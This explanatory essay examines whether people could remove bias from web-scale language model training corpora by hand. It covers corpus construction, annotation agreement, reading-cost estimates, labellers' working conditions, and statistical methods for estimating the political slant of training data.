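# The limits of manual annotation for removing bias from web-scale language model training data

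## What would it mean to remove bias from a training corpus by hand?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web, and then tune it to answer questions or follow instructions. The model processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens.

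*Pretraining*, a set of lecture notes by Hewitt and Deas from Columbia University, gives the rule for training a language model. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is −log p. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty as low as possible, and the surest way to lower it is to match the frequencies in the corpus. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times out of ten in the corpus, a model that fits the corpus well will give "she" a probability of about 0.9. The model therefore learns the corpus's prejudices, slants and gaps in the same way it learns grammar and geography.

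An obvious way to remove bias by hand is to have people read the text, mark whatever is biased, and take it out before training starts. This leaves much unspecified, starting with which version of the text people would read, since a corpus is built in several stages.

### How web pages become a corpus

The raw material usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and offers the archives for free. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, cannot visit everything, so it ranks addresses by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the well-linked core of the web. Obscure sites get lower priority. Common Crawl reports 2.2 billion pages for November 2026, but the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* points out that the archive is not a copy of the "entire web".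 Most of the pages are in English, and since December 2024 Common Crawl has asked speakers of other languages to suggest addresses to crawl, which already gives people some influence over what is collected.

A crawled page is an HTML file in which an article may sit among menus, footers and advertisements. An extraction program pulls out the running text, which is then called a document, the basic item of a corpus. Someone has to choose the program. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, who describe a large open corpus in *The FineWeb Datasets*, chose theirs partly by looking over the output, and preferred a tool that left less menu text behind than its rivals.

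Developers next select documents by language. A small classifier estimates each document's language with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the developers choose the cut-off. Penedo and colleagues kept a document if its score for English reached 0.65. Li, Zhou and colleagues required a score above 0.5 in *CuraWeb* (2026). For its older corpus C4, audited in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Google required 0.99, though with a different classifier. The sorting is imperfect at any cut-off. Hewitt and Deas reprint a document from FineWeb in which a blogger complains, in Portuguese, about Wikipedia's definition of particle physics; its long English quotations were evidently enough for it to pass the filter.

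Rule-based filters then remove documents that look like junk: too short, too repetitive, too full of symbols, or from an address on a list of spam and adult sites. Developers choose the thresholds, often by looking at charts and samples. Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse set of pages on more than fifty statistics, and one resulting rule drops any document in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Reflection's team was more methodical. They scored each candidate rule by the gain in average quality divided by the share of text removed, then inspected what the leading candidates would remove and keep before adopting one. Such inspection can catch harmful rules. Li and colleagues noticed that a standard threshold for the proportion of letters in a text was discarding pages of mathematics, and they lowered it from 0.8 to 0.26. The same kind of check would also reveal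 whether a rule was discarding text by or about a minority, but developers would have to think to run it.

The web contains many copies of the same text, so the next step is to remove duplicates. Software finds exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each text, and near-copies by comparing fingerprints of overlapping word sequences. Removing duplicates changes how often a claim appears in the training data, because an article that a thousand sites reprint will count only once.

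The remaining documents go through a classifier that filters for "quality", a word nobody has defined well. Hewitt and Deas describe the usual workaround, in which developers pick a source they trust, such as Wikipedia, and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a document came from that source rather than from a random set of web pages. They rank all the documents by this score and keep the highest-scoring ones. The developers choose Wikipedia as the model of good writing and don't have to judge each page individually.

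The last step is mixing, in which the developers decide how much of the final corpus comes from web pages, code, academic papers and other sources. They may repeat some documents and thin out others. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model that gives counts for every step, divides the web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, or 480 bins. The team trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to choose topic shares, based on predicted performance on benchmark tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering. Mixing is the only step that sets proportions directly, so a person worried about lopsided coverage would most want a say here, but choosing shares by benchmark performance sets no target for whose lives or opinions the text reflects.

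The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and language selection left 38.8 billion, removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and about 3.15 billion contributed text to the final mixture. A person reading the unfiltered documents would spend most of the day on spam and copies, but reading only the final mixture would mean never seeing what the filters had removed.

### Two senses of bias

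Document-level bias is prejudice or slant that a reader can see from a single text, without looking at the rest of the corpus. One example is a blog post arguing that women should not hold public office.

Corpus-level bias is a skew across the whole collection in who appears, what roles they have, and which views are common. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that in a random sample of 175,000 URLs from C4, 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where writers live, since many sites are hosted abroad, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain. This kind of skew can exist even if no individual page is biased or contains anything objectionable.

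"Removing" bias therefore means different things for the blog post and the American skew. An editor can delete the blog post or cut the offending passage, but the skew doesn't come from any particular document. Lowering the American share from 51.3% to 25% by deletion alone would mean discarding more than two thirds of the American pages, even though nothing is wrong with them individually. The editor would also first have to justify 25% as the right share. Instead of deleting pages, the editor could add text from other countries or give more weight to the text from those countries already in the corpus.

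Toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening text, is a third thing, and much of the filtering described as bias removal really targets it. Obscenities about a referee are toxic without showing prejudice against any group, while a polite essay on why immigrants make poor neighbours is prejudiced without using a rude word. The two overlap in slurs and hate speech. C4's makers were targeting toxicity when they used a blocklist, a list of words whose presence is enough for removal, to try to exclude "offensive language". Safety filtering can also leave bias out altogether. In its account of such filtering before training, *Beam Model Technical Report* names pornographic material and personal data but not bias.

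### Labels, votes and agreement

An annotator is a person who labels text by following written guidelines. In a bias task, the annotator might label each text "yes", "no" or "unsure" according to whether it attributes a fault to people because of their sex, religion or origin. The guidelines would also have to cover difficult cases, such as a novel with a bigoted character, a news report quoting a bigoted politician, or a history of segregation.

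Annotation guidelines rarely work unchanged on real documents, so teams revise them as they go. *Olmo 3* describes an example from privacy filtering. The team wanted to remove PDF files that exposed personal information, but could not decide which to remove from that information alone. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the bank statement is a problem. Over several rounds, manual annotators helped determine which types of document were unsuitable for public circulation and which personal details to consider. Judgments about bias also depend on context, and they are harder to make because people disagree about the answer.

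Because a single reader makes slips, projects often give each item to several annotators and keep the majority label. If three annotators each mislabel one document in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 3% of documents. This improvement depends on the errors being independent. Voting filters out lapses of attention, which differ from person to person, but not a blind spot that all three annotators share. If the project keeps only the majority label, it also loses the record of how close each vote was.

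To find out whether annotators are applying the guidelines in the same way, researchers measure how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who label at random will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The rarer a label is, the more often annotators agree by chance that a document doesn't have it, so the same percentage of agreement gives a lower kappa. If two annotators each flag 17% of documents as biased, and their choices are unrelated, both will flag the same document about 3% of the time (0.17 × 0.17) and both will pass it about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83), which makes chance agreement 72%. If they actually agree on 85% of documents, kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46. If each had flagged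 half the documents, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Rarity also makes filters harder to judge. Prevalence is the share of documents in a corpus that have a given property. Precision is the share of flagged documents that have the property, and recall is the share of documents with the property that are flagged. If 10,000 documents in a corpus of one million are biased, the prevalence of bias is 1%. If a filter flags 12,000 documents and 6,000 of them are biased, its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%.

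Precision is fairly easy to check by reading some of the flagged documents. Recall is harder to check because the 4,000 biased documents that the filter missed are scattered among the 988,000 it passed, and a reader would go through roughly 250 of those to find one. Reflection's team had the same problem with a detector for garbled, repetitive pages, which are also rare. They drew extra pages from the categories where failures were more likely, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection so the totals still represented the whole corpus. This method requires some prior idea of where the bad pages are.

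Published figures also need careful reading. Li and colleagues use "recall" to mean the share of high-quality documents that their rules keep, so a filter could have very high recall and still let through most of the biased text.

### The jobs people could do

People can do at least six different jobs in removing bias from a training corpus. The jobs differ mainly in how they extend judgements about the pages someone has read to the rest of the corpus.

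One job is choosing sources, as volunteers do when they send addresses to Common Crawl. People can also do this without knowing it. OpenAI collected web pages for GPT-2, its 2019 model, by following links from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, so thousands of Reddit users helped choose the training data. Another job is writing new examples that fill a gap or run against a stereotype. Both jobs select or add text, and neither requires anyone to find the bias already in the corpus.

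People can also label a seed set, a small collection from which a classifier learns to label the rest. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) labelled 5,000 Chinese samples by hand and used them to fine-tune a language model to supply quality annotations. Manual labelling ends at this early stage, and the model may repeat any errors in the 5,000 labels at scale.

A person can also check labels that a machine has already assigned. Increasingly, an LLM annotator, a large language model following a prompt that serves as its guidelines, labels the documents first. Reflection's team wrote such a prompt by hand for judging quality and tested it on a small set of hand-picked documents, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. The model's labels reached a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.82. However, the test documents had clear-cut answers, which questions about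 bias often lack.

A person may read a sample of documents only to measure what share of a corpus has some property, or to learn what a filter has been removing, without taking anything out of the corpus. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, researchers read 50 of the documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and that C4's blocklist had excluded, to see how many were actually offensive or sexual.

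Taken literally, removing bias by hand means reading every document and making a decision about each one. Only this approach has a person judge every text the model learns from. Developers do not attempt it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two recent models, describes the range of topics, languages and styles in web data as "infeasible to curate or enumerate manually".

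## How much of a corpus could people read?

The 23.8 trillion tokens on which Reflection trained its Beam model come to about 17.9 trillion words. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. One reading of the text by one person would therefore take:

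17.9 trillion words / 238 words a minute = 75 billion minutes = 1.25 billion hours

A full-time working year has about 2,000 hours, so 1.25 billion hours of reading would take 625,000 working years. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a median wage of 15 dollars an hour. At that wage, the reading would cost about 19 billion dollars.

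### Changing the assumptions

This first estimate counts some text more than once, because Reflection trained the model on its better documents repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 13.7 trillion unique tokens, each used 1.73 times on average. Annotators would have to read a repeated document only once, which lowers the estimated cost to about 11 billion dollars.

Annotators could also skip code and mathematics, where prejudice is rare. Reflection counts mathematics under "STEM", along with science and engineering. Dropping code and STEM leaves 7.4 trillion tokens, nearly all of it ordinary web text, which would cost 5.8 billion dollars to annotate. This probably excludes too much, since scientific writing can also make biased claims about race and sex.

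Other changes push the cost back up. Giving each text to three annotators triples it to 17.5 billion dollars, close to the original figure.

Annotators also have to choose a label, which takes longer than reading alone. A real labelling project gives some idea of how much longer. Perrigo (2023) described in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* how workers in Kenya labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. If we guess that the average was 400 words, 200 passages a shift works out at 148 words a minute, and 70 passages at 52.

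| What people read | Tokens (trillions) | Annotators per text | Words a minute | Working years | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training text, repeats included | 23.8 | 1 | 238 | 625,000 | $19 billion |
| Unique text | 13.7 | 1 | 238 | 360,000 | $11 billion |
| Unique text without code and STEM | 7.4 | 1 | 238 | 194,000 | $5.8 billion |
| Same text, three annotators | 7.4 | 3 | 238 | 582,000 | $17.5 billion |
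| Same, at the workers' pace | 7.4 | 3 | 148 | 940,000 | $28 billion |
| Same, at Sama's pace | 7.4 | 3 | 52 | 2.7 million | $80 billion |

People are worth employing as annotators because they can tell a bigoted article from a news report about bigotry. They have to follow what the text is saying to do that, so they can't skim. Brysbaert recounts an older estimate of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning a page for particular words, but a blocklist already does that scanning at almost no cost. Many annotators would read more slowly than 238 words a minute, since most adults read English non-fiction at between 175 and 300, and people reading it as a second language are slower on average.

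The table also covers only text that survived Reflection's filters. Catching the filters' mistakes would mean starting earlier, with the web text that remained after Reflection removed near-copies. That text came to 52.7 trillion tokens, not counting pages in other languages. Reading it once would take one person 1.4 million working years and cost about 41 billion dollars.

Reading other corpora would take a similar amount of time and money. FineWeb, the open corpus that Penedo and colleagues released in 2024, has 15 trillion tokens, so reading it once would take 394,000 working years and cost about 12 billion dollars. Corpora were much smaller a few years earlier. Perrigo wrote that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had trained on "hundreds of billions of words", and that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to go through them. This estimate is consistent with the arithmetic,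 since 300 people would need 35 years to read 300 billion words. They would need about 2,100 years to read Beam's training text.

### What people have labelled so far

One of the largest public collections of text that people have labelled for toxicity comes from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted reader comments on news sites. When it closed in 2017, it released its archive for research, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid for the labelling. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives the total as 1,999,516 comments. Jigsaw showed each one to 10 annotators, and some to more than 100. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which introduced the collection, reports that only 450,000 comments have labels for the identities they mention, such as a religion or a sexual orientation.

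Reflection had 97 billion web documents after removing exact copies, or about 48,500 for every labelled comment. Even if someone has since labelled a collection a hundred times larger, there would still be 485 documents for each label. Comments are much shorter than most web pages, so it also helps to compare reading times. If comments average 50 words, which is again a guess, reading the original collection ten times would take 70,000 hours, or 35 working years. Reading Beam's unique text, excluding code and STEM, three times would take 582,000 working years.

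Later projects mostly reused the same comments and collected more annotations for each one. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) collected 382,500 new annotations on 25,500 of them, or 15 per comment. The extra annotations help researchers study disagreement but cover no new text.

Labels for bias are even scarcer than labels for toxicity. *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022) also started from Jigsaw's data. Two annotators independently labelled a filtered selection of comments for social bias, recording which group each comment targeted and writing out the stereotype it implied. The finished set has 5,409 comments, and Reflection had about 18 million web documents for each one. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) reviewed other public datasets, most of them made from tweets. One dataset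 on misogyny has almost 4,000 entries, and a general one on abusive and hateful language has 80,000.

### Could a rich developer pay for it?

The largest developers could probably afford one full reading. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe the big clients of data workers as multi-trillion-dollar companies, and a company of that size could spend 17.5 billion dollars on labels if it thought they were worth it.

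Estimating the cost from what OpenAI paid leads to a similar conclusion and requires no assumption about reading speed. According to Perrigo, OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of 12.50 dollars an hour, so a nine-hour shift cost 112.50 dollars. Each passage therefore cost 45 to 75 cents by the workers' count of passages per shift, or 1.61 dollars by Sama's. The Olmo team's final mixture drew on about 3.15 billion web documents. At these prices, labeling each one three times would cost between 4 and 15 billion dollars.

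Recruiting enough annotators would be harder than paying them. Reflection completed Beam's main training run in under four weeks. To have people read the 7.4 trillion tokens three times in even a year, the company would need 582,000 full-time annotators, or 940,000 at the Kenyan workers' pace. Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the companies that build large models rely on "likely tens of thousands", while a letter from US legislators, quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, refers to millions around the world. The two figures may cover different things. Many data workers are part-time. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that Egyptians on online task platforms worked 12.3 hours a week on average, so it would take about three of them to fill one full-time post.

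A single reading would not be enough either, because developers rebuild their corpora as new crawls arrive. FineWeb combines 96 crawls. Successive crawls overlap heavily, so a developer could reuse many of the old labels. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. Suppose annotators had already labelled nine tenths of a new crawl of 2.2 billion pages. Three labels for each remaining page would cost 300 to 500 million dollars at 45 to 75 cents a label, and much less if the junk filters ran first. Keeping up with new crawls therefore looks affordable after the first reading. Changing the guidelines would cost more. If a developer decided that the definition of bias was too narrow, annotators would have to reread the documents they had passed under it.

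Annotation would cost less if people read only suspicious texts. Evans and colleagues cite an analysis in which automatic detectors found hate speech in 4% to 6% of a sample from Common Crawl. If annotators read only one document in twenty, the cost would fall from 17.5 billion dollars to about 900 million. But a detector would have to select those documents. Annotators could improve precision by rejecting texts it wrongly flagged, but they could not improve recall because they would never see the biased texts it missed, such as politely worded prejudice.

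Any version of the plan also needs labour for quality control. Sama employed quality analysts to check the work of junior labellers, and its hourly rate to OpenAI covered the analysts and team leaders as well as the labellers. The 15 dollars in the table is only a wage, so American annotators would cost more once a contractor added checking, training and management. Poor preparation also wastes work. Only 13% of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said they had been properly trained for every task they were assigned. A fact-checker in Florida blamed bad instructions for most of the unusable work, and described guidelines that were revised three or four times in quick succession.

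### Who does the work, and what it costs them

Developers buy most of this labour through intermediaries. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each. Most of the vendors are based in the United States, but much of the work goes to countries with lower wages.

Raymond and colleagues surveyed roughly 700 workers in Egypt, most of them young men and many with science or technical degrees. They earned an average of 1.22 dollars an hour, slightly above the country's average of 1.01 dollars, but struggled to find enough work, and to find it regularly. Their platform income averaged 59 dollars a month, compared with a minimum wage of about 147 dollars, and for many respondents it varied widely from month to month. Three quarters said they depended on the platforms to pay their bills. One worker described waiting 39 days for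 an intermediary to release a payment, and then longer for the money to reach a bank card.

Workers in the United States are better paid but have some of the same problems. Two thirds of the respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. A quarter relied on public assistance. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

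The time limits affect the labels as well as the workers. Among respondents whose employers set an expected time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At 238 words a minute, reading about 1,200 words would take the whole five minutes. Some workers said they lost pay if they ran over, which gives annotators a reason to guess whether a passage endorses a stereotype or only reports it instead of taking time to decide.

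Reading the texts can harm annotators. The roughly three dozen Kenyan workers whom Perrigo wrote about began labelling for OpenAI in late 2021. They took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was 1.52 dollars. All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality in front of a child. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed the workload, gave a pay range of 1.46 to 3.74 dollars and said therapists were available at any time. It ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects or lost their jobs.

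More recent accounts are similar. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography in Kenya for eight hours a day and then worked a second job writing messages for AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, though it is hard to know how much each job contributed. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health services. In the American survey, 62% of workers said their employer offered no mental health support, and 1% had a limit on the hours they spent on disturbing material. Scale AI, a large labelling company, told the news agency AFP that it warns workers about such material in advance, lets them stop at any time and runs an anonymous support line.

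Having people read only suspicious texts would be cheaper, but it would make this exposure worse for each annotator. If 4% to 6% of web documents contain hate speech, an annotator who reads 200 unsorted documents a shift would find it in about 8 to 12 of them. If a good detector had selected the 200, most of them would contain hate speech.

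## What can a labelled sample tell us about the whole?

Nobody can read a whole corpus, but annotators can find out how common a property is by reading a random sample. If they read n documents and a share p of them has the property, the standard error gives the typical distance between p and the true share in the corpus:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of random samples give a sample share p within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses samples to estimate how much political text several training corpora contain. Its sample from Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 model, had 473,837 documents, of which its classifiers labelled 3.84% left-leaning. The standard error is √(0.0384 × 0.9616 / 473,837), or 0.028 percentage points, so the margin of error is about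 0.055 points either way.

The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample would be just as precise for a corpus a thousand times larger, provided every document had an equal chance of selection. Much smaller samples are often good enough. If 5% of a corpus has some property, labelling 10,000 documents is enough to measure that share to within 0.43 percentage points. At 45 to 75 cents a label, the price implied by OpenAI's contracts in Kenya, this would cost $4,500 to $7,500.

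Rarer properties need larger samples, because a margin of 0.43 points is too wide for measuring something found in 0.1% of documents. To measure a share to within a tenth of its value, annotators would have to read about 7,300 documents if the share is 5%, and 384,000 if it is 0.1%.

### Finding rare documents

Some kinds of text are so rare that a sample will probably miss them. If a property occurs in one document in a million, the chance that n random documents include no example is 0.999999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about three million. Annotators would therefore have to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At 200 documents per nine-hour shift, this would take 67 working years. Yet the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3's final mixture would contain about 3,150 such cases.

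One remedy is to sample suspicious documents more heavily and give each of them less weight in the estimate, as Reflection's team did with garbled pages. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An existing classifier gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to enter the sample. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

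Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself, because the few low-scoring documents that entered the sample then had too much influence on the estimate.

If the rare text has a known wording, a computer can search the whole corpus for it. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine. With this index, a user can count the occurrences of any short phrase in less than half a second and retrieve the documents that contain it. They estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes a passage written by a model and finds stretches of the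 training data that match it word for word.

Searching a whole corpus removes sampling error, but the results still depend on what the search counts. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten whole corpora. Across the corpora, a classifier labelled between 1% and 16.5% of documents toxic, while a taxonomy of toxic terms flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. They also searched for phone numbers by their format and read 100 of the matches from each corpus. Of these, 94 were real phone numbers in RedPajama, a corpus of general text, but only 7 were in LAION-2B-en, a corpus of image captions.

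Prejudice is harder to search for than phone numbers. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that the original Infini-gram counts two terms as occurring together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, so it would miss a long article that names a group at the start and blames it for something at the end. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that also finds similar wordings in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. That should help find variants of a slogan, but not an argument made over several paragraphs, because there is no phrase to search for.

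### Left and right in training data

Ceron and colleagues needed a judgement about each document's meaning, so they took a random sample. They used reservoir sampling, which works in one pass and doesn't require knowing the total number of documents. For Dolma 3, the program first filled a reservoir with 500,000 documents. Each later document then replaced a random one in the reservoir with probability 500,000/i, where i was the later document's position in the sequence. Every document therefore had the same chance of being in the final sample. The team left out collections of code and mathematics, and removed text that wasn't in English.

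Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model chose neutral, the final label was the other model's. If one chose left and the other right, the final label was Gemma's.

| Dataset | Use | Documents classified | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
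| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Tuning, Olmo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preferred answers | Tuning, Olmo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, though the two highest ratios come from the data used for tuning. In the pretraining corpora, the ratio never exceeded 2.55.

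To check the machine labels, a master's student and one of the paper's authors labelled 200 documents from Dolma as supportive, opposed or neutral on eight policy issues. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 on restrictive financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection. The more experienced annotator, evidently the author, settled disagreements, so the "true" label for those documents is one person's opinion. The student was paid 15 euros an hour and took 22 hours, or about 6.6 minutes per document.

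The three labels are crude. "Neutral" covers both recipes and centrist essays, and the prompt defined left and right by the positions of the American Democrats and Republicans. Narendra Modi's government in India was among the 20 most common topics in both left-leaning and right-leaning documents in RefinedWeb and The Pile, and the classifiers labelled those documents on the same American scale. The prompt also listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. Since "estate tax" is the legal name, a plain guide to inheritance might have counted as left-leaning.

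### Correcting for classifier error

The classifiers also missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues tested them on news articles that people had already labelled, where recall was 0.59 for the left and 0.75 for the right. On the Dolma documents, it was 0.81 and 0.89. Taken alone, this would mean that the corpora lean further left than the table suggests. But a classifier can also call a neutral document left-leaning, and the measured share combines both kinds of error:

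measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false positive rate is the share of documents without the property that the classifier flags anyway. If the property is rare, this rate matters far more than recall, because nearly all documents lack the property and could be flagged by mistake. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true share and the false positive rate are both 0.1%. With a recall of 0.9, the measured share is 0.19%, almost double the true one.

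Solving the equation for the true share gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The correction needs a false positive rate, which Ceron and colleagues did not measure on documents from the corpora. They chose their 200 documents for their closeness in meaning to policy statements, then tested the left–right labels only on those that clearly leaned left or right. The classifiers assigned a side to 14% of the neutral news articles. They assigned a side to only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3, so the false positive rate there must be lower, but it could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. The next table applies the correction to Dolma 3, using the recall of 0.81 and 0.89 and several assumed false positive rates.

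| False positives, left | False positives, right | Corrected left share | Corrected right share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9 |

The published 95% interval for the Dolma 3 ratio, 1.73 to 1.82, accounts only for sampling error. Plausible classifier errors change the ratio far more, and in the last row they reverse it. A reversal seems unlikely, because among the documents Ceron and colleagues could match to a list of American news outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on the list counted as left-leaning, which weakens this evidence. The corpora probably lean left, but by an uncertain amount.

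*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a classifier is poor, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, which is then close to zero. Both rates also have to be measured on documents like those in the corpus. Assuming no false positives, using recall measured on news articles instead of web documents would raise the estimated left-leaning share of Dolma 3 from 4.7% to 6.5%.

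### Using a small human sample to correct many machine labels

A newer method corrects the estimate without calculating recall or false positives at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine machine labels for a large sample with human labels for a small random one:

estimate = machine's share in the large sample − (machine's share in the small sample − annotators' share in the small sample)

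Suppose a classifier flags 6% of a corpus of a million documents. Annotators read 2,000 of the documents, chosen at random, and flag 100, or 5%, while the classifier flags 130 of the same 2,000, or 6.5%. The classifier's rate in the sample is 1.5 points higher than the annotators', so the corrected estimate for the corpus is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5%. The annotators' 5% was probably a little high, since the classifier flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole corpus.

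The margin of error now depends mainly on how often the annotators and the classifier disagree. If the classifier flagged 40 documents that the annotators passed, and the annotators flagged 10 that the classifier missed, the margin is about 0.69 points. The 2,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 0.96 points, and matching the combined estimate would take about 3,800 human labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on galaxy images that volunteers had already labelled. They needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it to establish that more than a fifth of the galaxies had spiral arms. The reduction was smaller in a study of gene expression, from 900 labels to 764.

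The estimate is right on average even if the classifier is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out. A bad classifier can still make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the machine labels, down to zero if they are useless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches and proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the 1978 correction.

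The method would suit the political study, but it needs a random sample, and the study's 200 human-labelled documents weren't one. At the student's pace and pay, labelling 10,000 random documents would take 1,100 hours and cost 16,500 euros. The work should go faster than that, because each document would need a single left–right label instead of eight judgements about policy. If the annotators and the classifiers disagreed on 3% of documents, the estimated left-leaning share would have a margin of error of about 0.34 percentage points. However, the method treats the annotators' labels as correct, so if their politics affect what they call neutral, the corrected estimate will have the same slant.

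### Do models take on the slant of their corpora?

Ceron and colleagues also compared the policy stances in the corpora with those in the models' answers. They took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as "childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week". They put each statement to a model 2,160 times, varying the wording and the instructions, and averaged the answers into a stance between −1 and 1 on each of eight policy issues. For each dataset, they used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to label documents as supporting or opposing each policy, then calculated the stance as the number in support minus the number opposed, divided by the total of the two. Across seven pairs of models and datasets, the correlation between the models' and datasets' stances averaged 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

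Each correlation uses only eight points, one per issue, so most are imprecise. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and The Pile, it was 0.66, and the interval included zero.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get. Four are policies that the left tends to favour, such as a larger welfare state, and four are policies that the right tends to favour, such as limits on migration. In RefinedWeb, more documents supported than opposed each of the left's four policies, and the reverse was true of the right's four. By the published document counts, if a model always agreed with the left's policies and always disagreed with the right's, its stances would correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91. That is slightly higher than the correlation for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. A high correlation therefore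 shows little more than that a model and the corpus both lean left.

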